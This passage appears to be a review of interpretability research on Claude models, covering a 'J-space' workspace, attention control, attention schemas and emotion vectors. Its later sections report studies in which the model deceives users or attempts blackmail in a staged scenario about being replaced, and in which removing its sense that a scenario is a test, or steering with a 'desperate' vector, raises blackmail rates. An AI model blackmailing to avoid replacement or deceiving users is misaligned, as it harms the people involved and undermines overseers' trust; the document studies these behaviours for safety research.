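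A workspace should make one representation available for many purposes. To test this, the researchers applied the same swap from "France" to "China" in sentences about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Across 16 sentence types about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. Swaps usually failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words may not match the directions it uses.

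### Tasks that bypass the J-space

According to the theory, practised skills should not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still detected when the passage contained a French sentence. The same pattern held across eight passages. Without the swap, "Spanish" was in the J-space during every task, so the tasks differed only in whether the model relied on it.

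However, the researchers made this swap only in the question, so attention heads could still read the Spanish words in the passage. Another result is harder to explain this way. A model continuing a text with fixed-width lines has to track how many characters the current line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place although no numbers appeared in its J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the same replacement changed "F" to "S". The replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines. The model apparently keeps a count outside the J-space and brings it in when a task requires it.

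To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers. They kept vectors for words the model was likely to output next, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning more than its immediate output. Scores hardly changed for multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, or judging sentiment and grammar, even with the widest band. Accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero. The ablated Sonnet 4.5 performed well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on summarising, translation, analogies, ciphers, sonnets and trivia. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

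These results only partly match the human distinction between automatic and deliberate tasks. For example, the ablation badly damaged performance on trivia questions, which mostly require simple recall. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" tasks could be defined, for a language model, as those that do not need it. But then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition and would no longer support the theory.

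A milder ablation of the J-space made the model's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness flat and mechanical, though still fluent, while other disturbances of the same size had little effect. But the model's descriptions of an imagined person's feelings changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, and the result is little evidence either way about whether the model has experiences.

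### Capacity and delay

In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical token position. Gurnee and colleagues got this number by adding vectors to a reconstruction of the activation until another vector improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. Together these vectors account for at most 10% of the activation's variance. The count is not directly comparable to the usual estimate of three or four items in human working memory, because several vectors can belong to one idea. For example, after the model read only the word "shark", its J-space contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

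Lists of 80 words give a better comparison. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words already read at any point across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared in the J-space within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read, so the model was representing the category rather than remembering the items. When a list switched from animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals.

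Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the J-space holds a small number of coherent ideas, and perhaps a single overall state of mind. Butlin and colleagues are more cautious because the lens can only detect concepts with single-token names, and a word like "photosynthesis" takes several tokens in Claude's vocabulary. The true workspace, if there is one, might therefore contain ideas that this method cannot count.

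People also struggle to do two demanding things at once. To look for a similar limit, Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. Thinking about citrus fruits hardly interfered with thinking about farm animals. At tokens where one concept was in the J-space, the other was too 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. But when the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out $3^2-2$, the concept and the answer mostly appeared at different tokens. They shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The answer still appeared in the J-space at some point in the sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model did the calculation without also thinking about citrus fruits. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of limited capacity, but doubt that the limits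 are necessarily like people's.

The J-space differs most from human working memory in how information is maintained over time. People lose items within seconds unless they keep them active. In a transformer, a concept can drop out of the J-space and later be recovered from an earlier token through attention, so there is less need to maintain it there.

One preliminary experiment suggests that the J-space helps Claude bridge a delay. The experiment adapts trace conditioning, in which people learn that one stimulus predicts another. They can learn this without awareness when the two stimuli overlap, but not when a gap of a second or two separates them. The researchers wrote sequences in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of words in between. A sequence that began with "violin", for example, always ended with "river". Dehaene and Naccache report that ablating the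 J-space impaired the prediction at longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Longer gaps may be harder in general, so a convincing version would need to show that removing other directions of similar strength does not have the same effect.

### Ignition and recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft did not demonstrate ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then tested how the model handled ambiguous words by completing sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a weighted mixture of the initial vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly from one country to the other as the weights changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Meaningful words also begin to appear in the J-space at roughly this depth. At the most ambiguous mixtures,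 the model settled on one country in some sentences and the other country in others.

This resembles ignition, but the variation here came from different sentences, whereas in the brain the same stimulus can produce different outcomes on different trials. The part of the activation outside the J-space also switched abruptly, though a little later and less sharply, so commitment to one interpretation is not unique to the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache consider ignition only partly demonstrated. They suggest showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to test whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast.

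Dehaene and Naccache see the lack of recurrent activity as a more basic difference. Loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, and activity continues even when a person is resting. A transformer has no such loops within a forward pass and no activity between requests. They mention two things that could partly make up for this. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and the model reads its own output when it produces the next token. But each token carries far less information than the activations that produced it.

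### A set, a stream or a workspace

A global workspace also has to broadcast its contents. Gurnee and colleagues found that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They also found a small group of attention heads that copy J-lens vectors from one position to another unusually strongly and accurately. Ablating these heads removed about a third of the 25 top-ranked J-lens words in the most affected layers, compared with 14% for the same number of random heads. Ablating the small group changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, so these heads seem to act mainly on the J-space.

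Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. A privileged stream would also need some unity, for example if its contents competed for entry and influenced what came next. A full global workspace would also connect specialised modules and send the same information to all of them.

They find the evidence for a privileged set strong. The evidence for a stream is suggestive, since capacity seems limited and earlier steps of reasoning affect later ones. But the J-lens picks out directions that influence the output, so their unusually wide effects may be unsurprising, even if each direction works through its own mechanism. The results for attention heads are averages, and each head might carry only fragments of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found no clear evidence of separate modules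 and do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

A privileged set is enough for a functional analogue of one part of working memory, which is keeping an intermediate result available for the next step. The comparison with a global workspace depends much more on organisation, for which the evidence is weaker.

The commentators disagree about what the findings imply for experience. Dehaene and Naccache think that explaining how conscious information is processed will leave no further question about experience. Butlin and colleagues treat experience as a separate question and regard the results as modest evidence for it in language models, but remain highly uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

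### What post-training changes

The base model already has a J-space, but training it as an assistant changed what the J-space contains. In one test, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said that the pain was gone. While still reading the message, the post-trained model had "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in its J-space, whereas the base model had "pain", "now" and "feels". When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, the post-trained model had "safe" and "safely" instead. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same difference between the models when users mentioned a death in passing. Both models eventually expressed sympathy, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" appeared more strongly in the post-trained model's J-space before its turn to reply.

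The post-trained J-space also contains words that seem to comment on the model's own behaviour. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared when the model was about to speak as another character. The researchers made the model begin an answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, although the model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases. Words for failure appeared when the researchers told the model not to think of something. Dehaene and Naccache call such findings preliminary signs of self-monitoring.

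These unspoken assessments can affect behaviour. In a staged scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional", and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed about 30 J-lens vectors for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the rate at which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda points out that removing the vectors also makes the model less likely to write those words, and that writing them may itself influence what it does next. The ablation therefore does not isolate the effect of the unspoken assessment.

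### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model reasons using representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They started the model on 10,000 tasks and interrupted each one partway through.
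2. They inserted a question that asked it to reflect, such as whether there were principles it should be considering.
3. To obtain a good answer, they had the model write one with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude in view.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce that answer from the task and the question alone.

After the training, the model was less dishonest in two evaluations, even though the training never rewarded better behaviour in the tasks themselves and the evaluations included no request to reflect. In the first, the model had to summarise its progress after an agent in the same role had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the second, its instructions contained a hidden directive to deceive the user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

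After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the J-space before the model wrote anything. Removing the J-lens vectors for these words raised the trained model's dishonesty score to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25, so nearly all the improvement depended on them. The deception results are less clear, because removing the vectors raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48 as well as the trained model's from 0.05 to 0.23. Part of the trained model's increase may therefore have nothing to do with the training.

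Nanda likes the technique but considers it weak evidence for the J-space in particular, because many theories of how language models work could have suggested the technique. The ablation is more specific evidence, since it links the change in behaviour to particular J-lens vectors.

### Tests on other models

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used 25 texts to fit a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swaps weakly influenced what the model reported. The division into early, middle and late layers was visible but less clean than in Claude. The experiments on translating concepts between languages and on recognising misspelt words replicated well.

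The reasoning experiments replicated less well. Those on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may be due to mistakes in the experiments or to the model being less capable. In multi-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate step did change the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is close to the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, a model could find the answer without first identifying the country. The comparison of depths makes this explanation unlikely for Claude, but the replication could not rule it out for Qwen.

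The team also found that some Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary that stand for whole phrases, such as "what does this mean", often appeared in the J-space when a sentence was ambiguous, as in the joke that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise puns and wordplay. Claude may have similar representations that the lens cannot detect because English has no single token for them.

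Nanda considers it well established that some internal store for intermediate results exists, but doubts several of the finer claims about its structure. Other tests are at an early stage. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result for a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models, so GPT-2 may lack a J-space, or the lens may work poorly on it. *JLence* reimplements the method for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters, and *Inkling J-space lens* provides a lens for a model with about 950 billion. Fitting a lens shows the method is practical at that size, but testing for a workspace also requires the swaps and ablations.

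Researchers also don't know when the J-space forms. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished base model with its post-trained version, so their comparison doesn't show whether the structure develops gradually or appears suddenly, as induction heads do. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lenses for successive stages of an open model's training, so researchers can now look for when swapping an intermediate step begins to change the answer.

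## Attention: attention heads and control over what is represented

Psychologists and transformer designers both use the word "attention" for selecting some information over the rest. An induction head, for example, copies mostly from one token out of hundreds. Psychologists also use the word for deliberate control, as when someone in a noisy station listens for the announcement of their train. Evidence for such control in language models comes mainly from experiments in which researchers tell a model to copy one sentence while thinking about something else.

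### How a head divides its attention

An attention head scores each available position by matching its query against the key there. The softmax then turns the score $s_{t'}$ of each position $t'$ into the weight that its value receives:

$$w_{t'} = \frac{e^{s_{t'}}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose a head at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" can attend only to "keys", with a score of 2, and "to", with a score of 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$ and $1/8.39 \approx 0.12$. If the value at "keys" contains a 1 to mark the plural and the value at "to" contains a 0, the head writes 0.88 into the residual stream. If the score for "keys" were 5, its weight would be 0.99. Selection is therefore a matter of degree, though large differences in score make it almost all-or-nothing.

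A head's attention weights must sum to one, so giving more weight to one position leaves less for the others. This competition is the part of the formula that most resembles attention as psychologists study it.

### Selection and control in people

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes attention as the ability to "flexibly control limited computational resources". Experiments from the 1950s demonstrated these limits by having people listen to a different message in each ear and repeat one of them aloud. Afterwards they could say almost nothing about the other message, and many had not noticed when it changed from English to German. Control can be top-down, when a person's goals determine what they attend to, or bottom-up, when something like a sudden bang captures their attention.

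A standard attention head has no comparable limit. It calculates a score for every position before it can give any of them a low weight, so ignoring a token saves almost no computation. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this comes to about 500,000 scores. Each layer also has many heads, which can attend to different places at the same time. A conference talk, *Attention as Interpretable Information Processing in Machine Learning Systems*, makes the point that such systems need not share the limits that make people prioritise. Some recent models are closer to human attention in this respect. DeepSeek's V3.2, for instance, first scores earlier tokens with a method that takes little computation, then runs full attention only on the highest-scoring ones.

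Top-down control is harder to locate. A head computes its query from the residual stream, which may contain information about an instruction, so the instruction can change where the head attends. But every other component reads the same stream, and no term in the attention formula represents a goal. If a model has something like top-down control, it must come from many components working together. Lindsay notes that the relationship between biological attention and its namesake in artificial networks is not always clear, and these differences are a large part of the reason.

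### Whether attention weights explain an output

Attention weights can be misleading even as a guide to what influenced an output. Before transformers became standard, researchers often added a single attention layer to a recurrent network and presented its weights as an explanation, for example by highlighting the words in a film review that had supposedly made the network classify it as negative. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* and found that the weights usually correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed the word. They could also often find very different weights that gave nearly the same output.

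In the example with two words, if the values at both positions are 3, the output is 3 whatever the weights are. In a recurrent network, the vector at each position already contains information about the surrounding words, so the vectors at several positions may contain much the same information.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each example while leaving the rest of the network fixed, whereas a real network learns all its parts together. They found it harder to train whole networks to give the same predictions with different weights. When they passed the weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context, the original weights helped it more than the alternative ones did. On some datasets, however, a network with equal weights did about as well as one with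 learned weights, so attention could not have explained much there. They concluded that whether attention explains a network's predictions depends on the task and on what one expects of an explanation.

Attention weights alone don't show how much each position contributes to a transformer head's output, because a position's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. If two positions have weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and values of 0.1 and 5, their contributions are 0.088 and 0.6, so the second contributes almost seven times as much despite its lower weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that BERT often gives heavy weights to punctuation and separator tokens whose value vectors are small. Many language models similarly put a large share of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. A common explanation is that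 a head's weights must sum to one even when it has nothing useful to copy.

Researchers now mostly use attention patterns to form hypotheses about a head, which they then test by ablation or patching, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads. A pattern is good evidence of where a head reads from, but not of what it copies or whether the rest of the network uses it.

### Thinking about one thing while writing another

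A better candidate for top-down attention is a model's ability to change what it represents when asked to. Jack Lindsey (2025) tested this in nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The prompt asked the model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The control prompt asked it not to think about the word. Lindsey then compared the activations at each token of the sentence with a concept vector for that word.

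In all nine models, the activations matched the concept vector more closely when the model was told to think about the word. The match was weaker when the model was told not to, but still closer than for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Lindsey also tried prompts that mentioned the word in positive or negative phrases without directing the model to do anything, and these produced a much smaller difference or none. The model was therefore responding to more than the tone of the surrounding words.

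In some models, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the concept faded to its baseline level by the final layer. It resembled a silent thought in that, by then, it had effectively no influence on the next word. A simple alternative explanation for the fading, which Lindsey also raises, is that a capable model may be so confident about the next word that this prediction overwhelms everything else.

An earlier study, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, found that models could also shift their activations along a chosen direction after seeing labelled examples. Lindsey points out that that study's prompt called for text resembling one set of examples, so the shift might have been a by-product of preparing to write such text. Telling the model to copy an unrelated sentence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model might prepare to talk about aquariums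 even when it can't.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment using the J-lens, which reads off the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word across a range of layers, while "fruit", "imagine" and "focused" appeared at intermediate layers. In the last few layers, the lens showed only the rest of "crookedly". When told to work out $3^2-2$ instead, the model did the calculation while copying the sentence, and the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers at the same token.

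Without any instruction, the target concept almost never appeared in the J-space. Instructing the model to think about it made it appear on a substantial share of trials, and larger models tended to do better. But much of this effect came from the word simply being in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues named the concept without asking the model to do anything with it, it still entered the J-space on most trials, and asking the model to focus on it added only a little.

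The clearest evidence of control comes from prompts meant to keep a concept out of the model's representations. When told not to think about a concept, the models represented it about as strongly as when the prompt merely mentioned it. People have a similar difficulty, known as the white bear effect after an experiment that asked them not to think of one. But when the prompt described the concept as irrelevant to the task, it was represented much more weakly than after a mere mention in every model. Priming by the word alone cannot explain this reduction. Psychologists consider ignoring irrelevant information part of attention, and the models did this better than they followed instructions not to think about something.

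### What an instruction changes

Models also adjust what they represent without being told to hold a particular concept in mind. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the J-space while it read the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared in the J-space at three positions in the passage. As with line length, the model used the information both times but brought it into the J-space only when asked about it.

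Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether instructions change the model's representation of the text itself. They gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. They also built a probe for Python code and removed its J-space component. The instruction raised "python" in the J-lens but hardly changed the probe's output, whereas real Python code changed it strongly. They found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. In all four categories, real examples typically changed the probe's output by three to six standard deviations, and instructions changed it by about one at most.

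Human attention can alter perception as well as thought. Attending to part of a scene strengthens the response of visual neurons to whatever is there. In these experiments, by contrast, the instruction added a label that the model could report and reason with, but left the underlying processing of the text almost unchanged. This is closer to imagining something than to looking harder at it. The result also supports selectivity, since the instruction affected the J-space and had little effect on anything else.

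The mechanism is unknown. Lindsey suggests that an instruction might make the model mark the tokens of the coming sentence as relevant, so that certain attention heads bring the concept to them. The model could have developed this marking simply to write about whatever a user requests. The weights provide some indirect evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens vectors interact strongly with the parts of attention heads that carry content, and more weakly with the queries and keys that determine where heads attend. If such marks exist, many may therefore lie outside the J-space, and the model might control its attention through signals it cannot easily report. Researchers could test the proposal by patching keys from a prompt with an instruction to think about aquariums into one with an instruction not to.

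### Naming a concept and avoiding it

In the copying experiments, the model writes the same sentence with or without the concept, so the results support the claim that the concept is present but provide little evidence about whether the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model has to hold back an obvious answer.

They wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it. One described a trip that included croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either the country described or a different one. They kept 63 items on which the model gave the implied answer with a probability of at least 85% in the first case and at most 15% in the second. They then ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept, here "France", at one of two depths.

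Late in the network, the ablation made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as expected if the vector there represents the word the model is about to say. Between about 38% and 54% of the way through the network, the ablation left naming almost intact but made the model say the word about five times as often when told to avoid it. Ablating another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect, so general disruption does not explain the result. The model rarely failed before the ablation, so a fivefold increase does not mean that it failed on most trials.

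Dehaene and Naccache had suggested a test of this kind, based on experiments with people. Someone who sees a word too briefly to notice it becomes more likely to use it later, even when told to avoid it, whereas someone who sees it clearly can follow the instruction. The word can influence behaviour whether or not the person notices it, but avoiding it seems to require awareness. Similarly, the clues could still lead Claude to say "France" without the early J-space vector, but Claude needed that vector to avoid saying it. Dehaene and Naccache compare the vector's role to that of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people and other primates suppress habitual responses.

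This is the best evidence that such control affects behaviour, though it may not reveal a mechanism for suppression. To avoid France, the model must first identify it and then choose something else, and removing intermediate results from the J-space disrupts multi-step tasks in general. A comparison task could ask for the capital of the country described, which also requires identifying France but not suppressing anything. If early ablation impaired both tasks equally, the result would be better described as a failure of working memory.

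### "Damn"

A model might register when it fails to control what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence. The word "bridge" still appeared in its J-space, along with "damn", a possible sign that the model registered the failure.

They repeated this with 40 concepts, most of them famous names, and counted a word as present if it reached the top five at any token of the copied sentence. Both the base and the post-trained model copied every sentence perfectly, so their output didn't show what was happening.

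| Word in the J-space when told not to think of the concept | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "damn" | 30% of trials | 82% of trials |
| a word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |

Neither kind of word ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Dehaene and Naccache compare the finding to error monitoring, in which people's brains register a mistake, often before anyone points it out. They think a conscious machine would need two functions, such monitoring and a global workspace.

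However, the words may be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the failure. The concept entered the J-space on nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes to compare with the failures. Language models are also trained on many texts in which someone tries not to think of something and fails, so the instruction alone might elicit words about failure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. Removing the concept's J-lens vector while keeping the instruction would distinguish the two explanations. If the model registers its own failure, "damn" should then become rarer.

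### Attention schema theory

A system that monitors its own attention may control it better. This idea is the basis of the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory. The brain keeps a simplified model of the arm's position and movement, called the body schema, to move the arm accurately. Graziano proposes that it also keeps a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema, which represents what the brain is attending to and what is likely to follow.

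The theory then uses this model to explain why people say they are conscious. An attention schema would leave out neurons and competing signals, just as the body schema leaves out individual muscle fibres. It would depict attention more simply, as an inner power to take hold of an object and know it. Graziano argues that when people describe their awareness, they are reporting the contents of this model. The theory therefore claims both that a model of attention helps to control attention and that this model is the source of what people say about experience. Researchers can test these two claims separately.

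In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested the first claim with a small network that learned to play a catching game by trial and error. A ball moved through a grid full of visual noise, and the network controlled both a paddle and a "spotlight" that removed the noise from the squares it covered. One version of the network also received an attention schema, a second grid that showed where the spotlight was. This version learned to follow and catch the ball, but its performance dropped sharply when the schema was disabled after training. A version that never had the schema learned poorly, although it received enough information to master the task in principle.

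The drop after training is weak evidence, since almost any network performs worse when it loses an input it has learned to use. It is more informative that the second version learned poorly. But Wilterson and Graziano built the schema themselves and kept it accurate, so their result does not show that a network would develop one on its own. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) addressed this by giving a similar network spare capacity with no assigned use. The harder it was for the network to determine where its attention was, the more of this capacity it used to track it.

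*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) used networks with transformer-style attention, which are closer to language models. Networks with an added schema were better at judging what other networks were attending to. Their own attention also became easier for other networks to judge, and pairs of them did better on a cooperative task. Making the networks more complex in other ways did not produce the same benefits. Together, the three studies reasonably support the claim about control, at least in small networks and simple tasks. They do not test the claim about experience, because none of these networks produces descriptions of itself.

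### Whether language models have an attention schema

Language models describe themselves, but nobody designs them with an attention schema, so researchers would have to find one that formed in training. Gurnee and colleagues argue that if the theory applied to Claude, its J-space should contain descriptions of what the model is doing as well as the material it is working on. They found some such descriptions during the copying task, when words such as "imagine" and "focused" appeared, often in earlier layers than the concept itself. When Sonnet 4.5 narrated its stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the ten highest-ranked words at 58% of the layers and positions they examined, and "feeling" at 17%.

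These words also have a simpler explanation. The copying prompts told the model to concentrate on something, and the other prompts asked about its thoughts, so words for thinking may just represent the topic or the task. An attention schema would have to track the model's attention as it changed. If the model's focus lapsed, or moved from citrus fruits to farm animals, the schema should change too, even though the instruction stayed the same. "Damn" would be a good candidate for part of such a schema if it followed actual lapses.

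It is also unclear which process a schema in a language model would represent. It might track the weights of attention heads or which concepts have entered the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier work on models that process both images and text, in which a small set of heads in the middle layers controls both where the model attends in an image and what it reports looking at. This connects attention with reports about attention, but the heads might produce the reports directly, without a separate model of attention.

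Wilterson and Graziano's experiment suggests a more direct test, in which researchers ablate the J-lens vectors for words such as "focused" and "thinking" while a model tries to keep citrus fruits in mind. If these words belong to an internal model of attention that helps control attention, "orange" should fade sooner or other concepts should intrude more often. If they only describe the task, removing them should barely affect how well the model holds the concept.

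## Emotion: the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

An emotion vector is a concept vector for an emotion such as fear or pride. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built 171 of them for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Gurnee and colleagues studied the J-space. Steering with some of these vectors changed which activities the model preferred and how often it cheated, flattered users or attempted blackmail. The researchers use the term functional emotion for behaviour that resembles that of a person under an emotion and is driven by an internal representation of that emotion concept. They don't claim that the model feels anything. Critics mostly accept that the vectors affect behaviour, but doubt that this is enough to fill the role that emotions play in people.

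### Making the vectors

The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about a frightened person had to convey fear through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. This makes it less likely that a vector for anger merely detects the word "angry".

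They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the raw vector is

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}.$$

Subtracting the overall average removes whatever all the stories have in common, including the fact that they are stories.

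The raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions of greatest variation, keeping enough to account for half the variance. They then removed the component along each of these directions from every emotion vector. This made the readings less noisy, but the main findings also held with the raw vectors. Most of the readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

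### Testing the vectors on other text

Across a large collection of documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also responded to prompts that implied their emotion without naming it. For instance, the "desperate" vector responded to a prompt from a user who had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice.

In a more demanding test, the researchers changed only the dose of Tylenol that a user mentions taking for back pain. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and activation of the "calm" vector fell as the dose became life-threatening. In another version, the user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and says the pain is gone. The early layers showed no clear difference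 between the doses, but in later layers "terrified" was higher for the larger dose. The vector must therefore depend on what the dose implies, since the words are almost identical and the user's mood is good in both cases. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "dangerous" in the J-space for a similar message.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions using two dimensions: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from quiet to intense. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differed most. The first accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. People had rated 45 of the emotions in an earlier study. For those 45, positions along the first direction correlated with the human ratings of valence at $r = 0.81$, and positions along the second correlated with the ratings of arousal at $r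 = 0.66$.

The researchers do not find this surprising, because they expect that a simple model for turning text into vectors would reveal a similar structure in the stories, or even in the emotion words alone. The match shows that the vectors capture how people distinguish emotions in writing, but not that the model uses those distinctions.

Other models have a similar structure. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports dimensions of valence and arousal in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Hollowell repeated the original procedure on the base version of Gemma-2-27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Sonnet 4.5 (*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, 2026). Valence correlated with human ratings at 0.72. Arousal correlated at 0.67, slightly above the original figure, but only in late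 layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

Hollowell also found that at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Even when a document contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors therefore do more than detect emotion words, but the tokens that activate them most are a poor guide to what they represent.

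Since Gemma is a different model and had no training as an assistant, the structure probably comes from learning to predict text. But Claude wrote the stories in both studies, so the shared structure could partly reflect how Claude writes about emotion. Running the same stories through copies of Gemma with random weights would show how much of the structure comes from the trained layers.

### Effects on preferences

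To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between every pair of activities from a list of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess, so a higher score means the model is expected to choose that activity more often. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

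They then recorded how strongly the vectors activated while the model read about each activity separately. Activities that activated "blissful" more strongly tended to have higher scores ($r = 0.71$), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to have lower ones ($r = -0.74$). Next, they steered the model while it read half of the activities but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after steering with "blissful" and about 15% after steering with "hostile".

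The researchers tried 35 vectors in this way. The more closely a vector had tracked the model's preferences before steering, the more it changed them ($r = 0.85$). This is good evidence that the model uses these vectors. However, the steering may have changed more than the model's preferences. The researchers added the vector while the model was reading the description of the activity, and the vector was half as long as a typical activation, which is a large addition. With "hostile" added, the model might have interpreted the activity itself as hostile, and not merely liked it less.

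### Effects on blackmail

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads in the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised such tests too often to attempt blackmail in them. They steered the snapshot throughout the test with vectors 5% as long as a typical activation. Each row of the table is a separate condition in one version of the scenario.

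| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "desperate" added | 72% |
| "desperate" subtracted | 0% |
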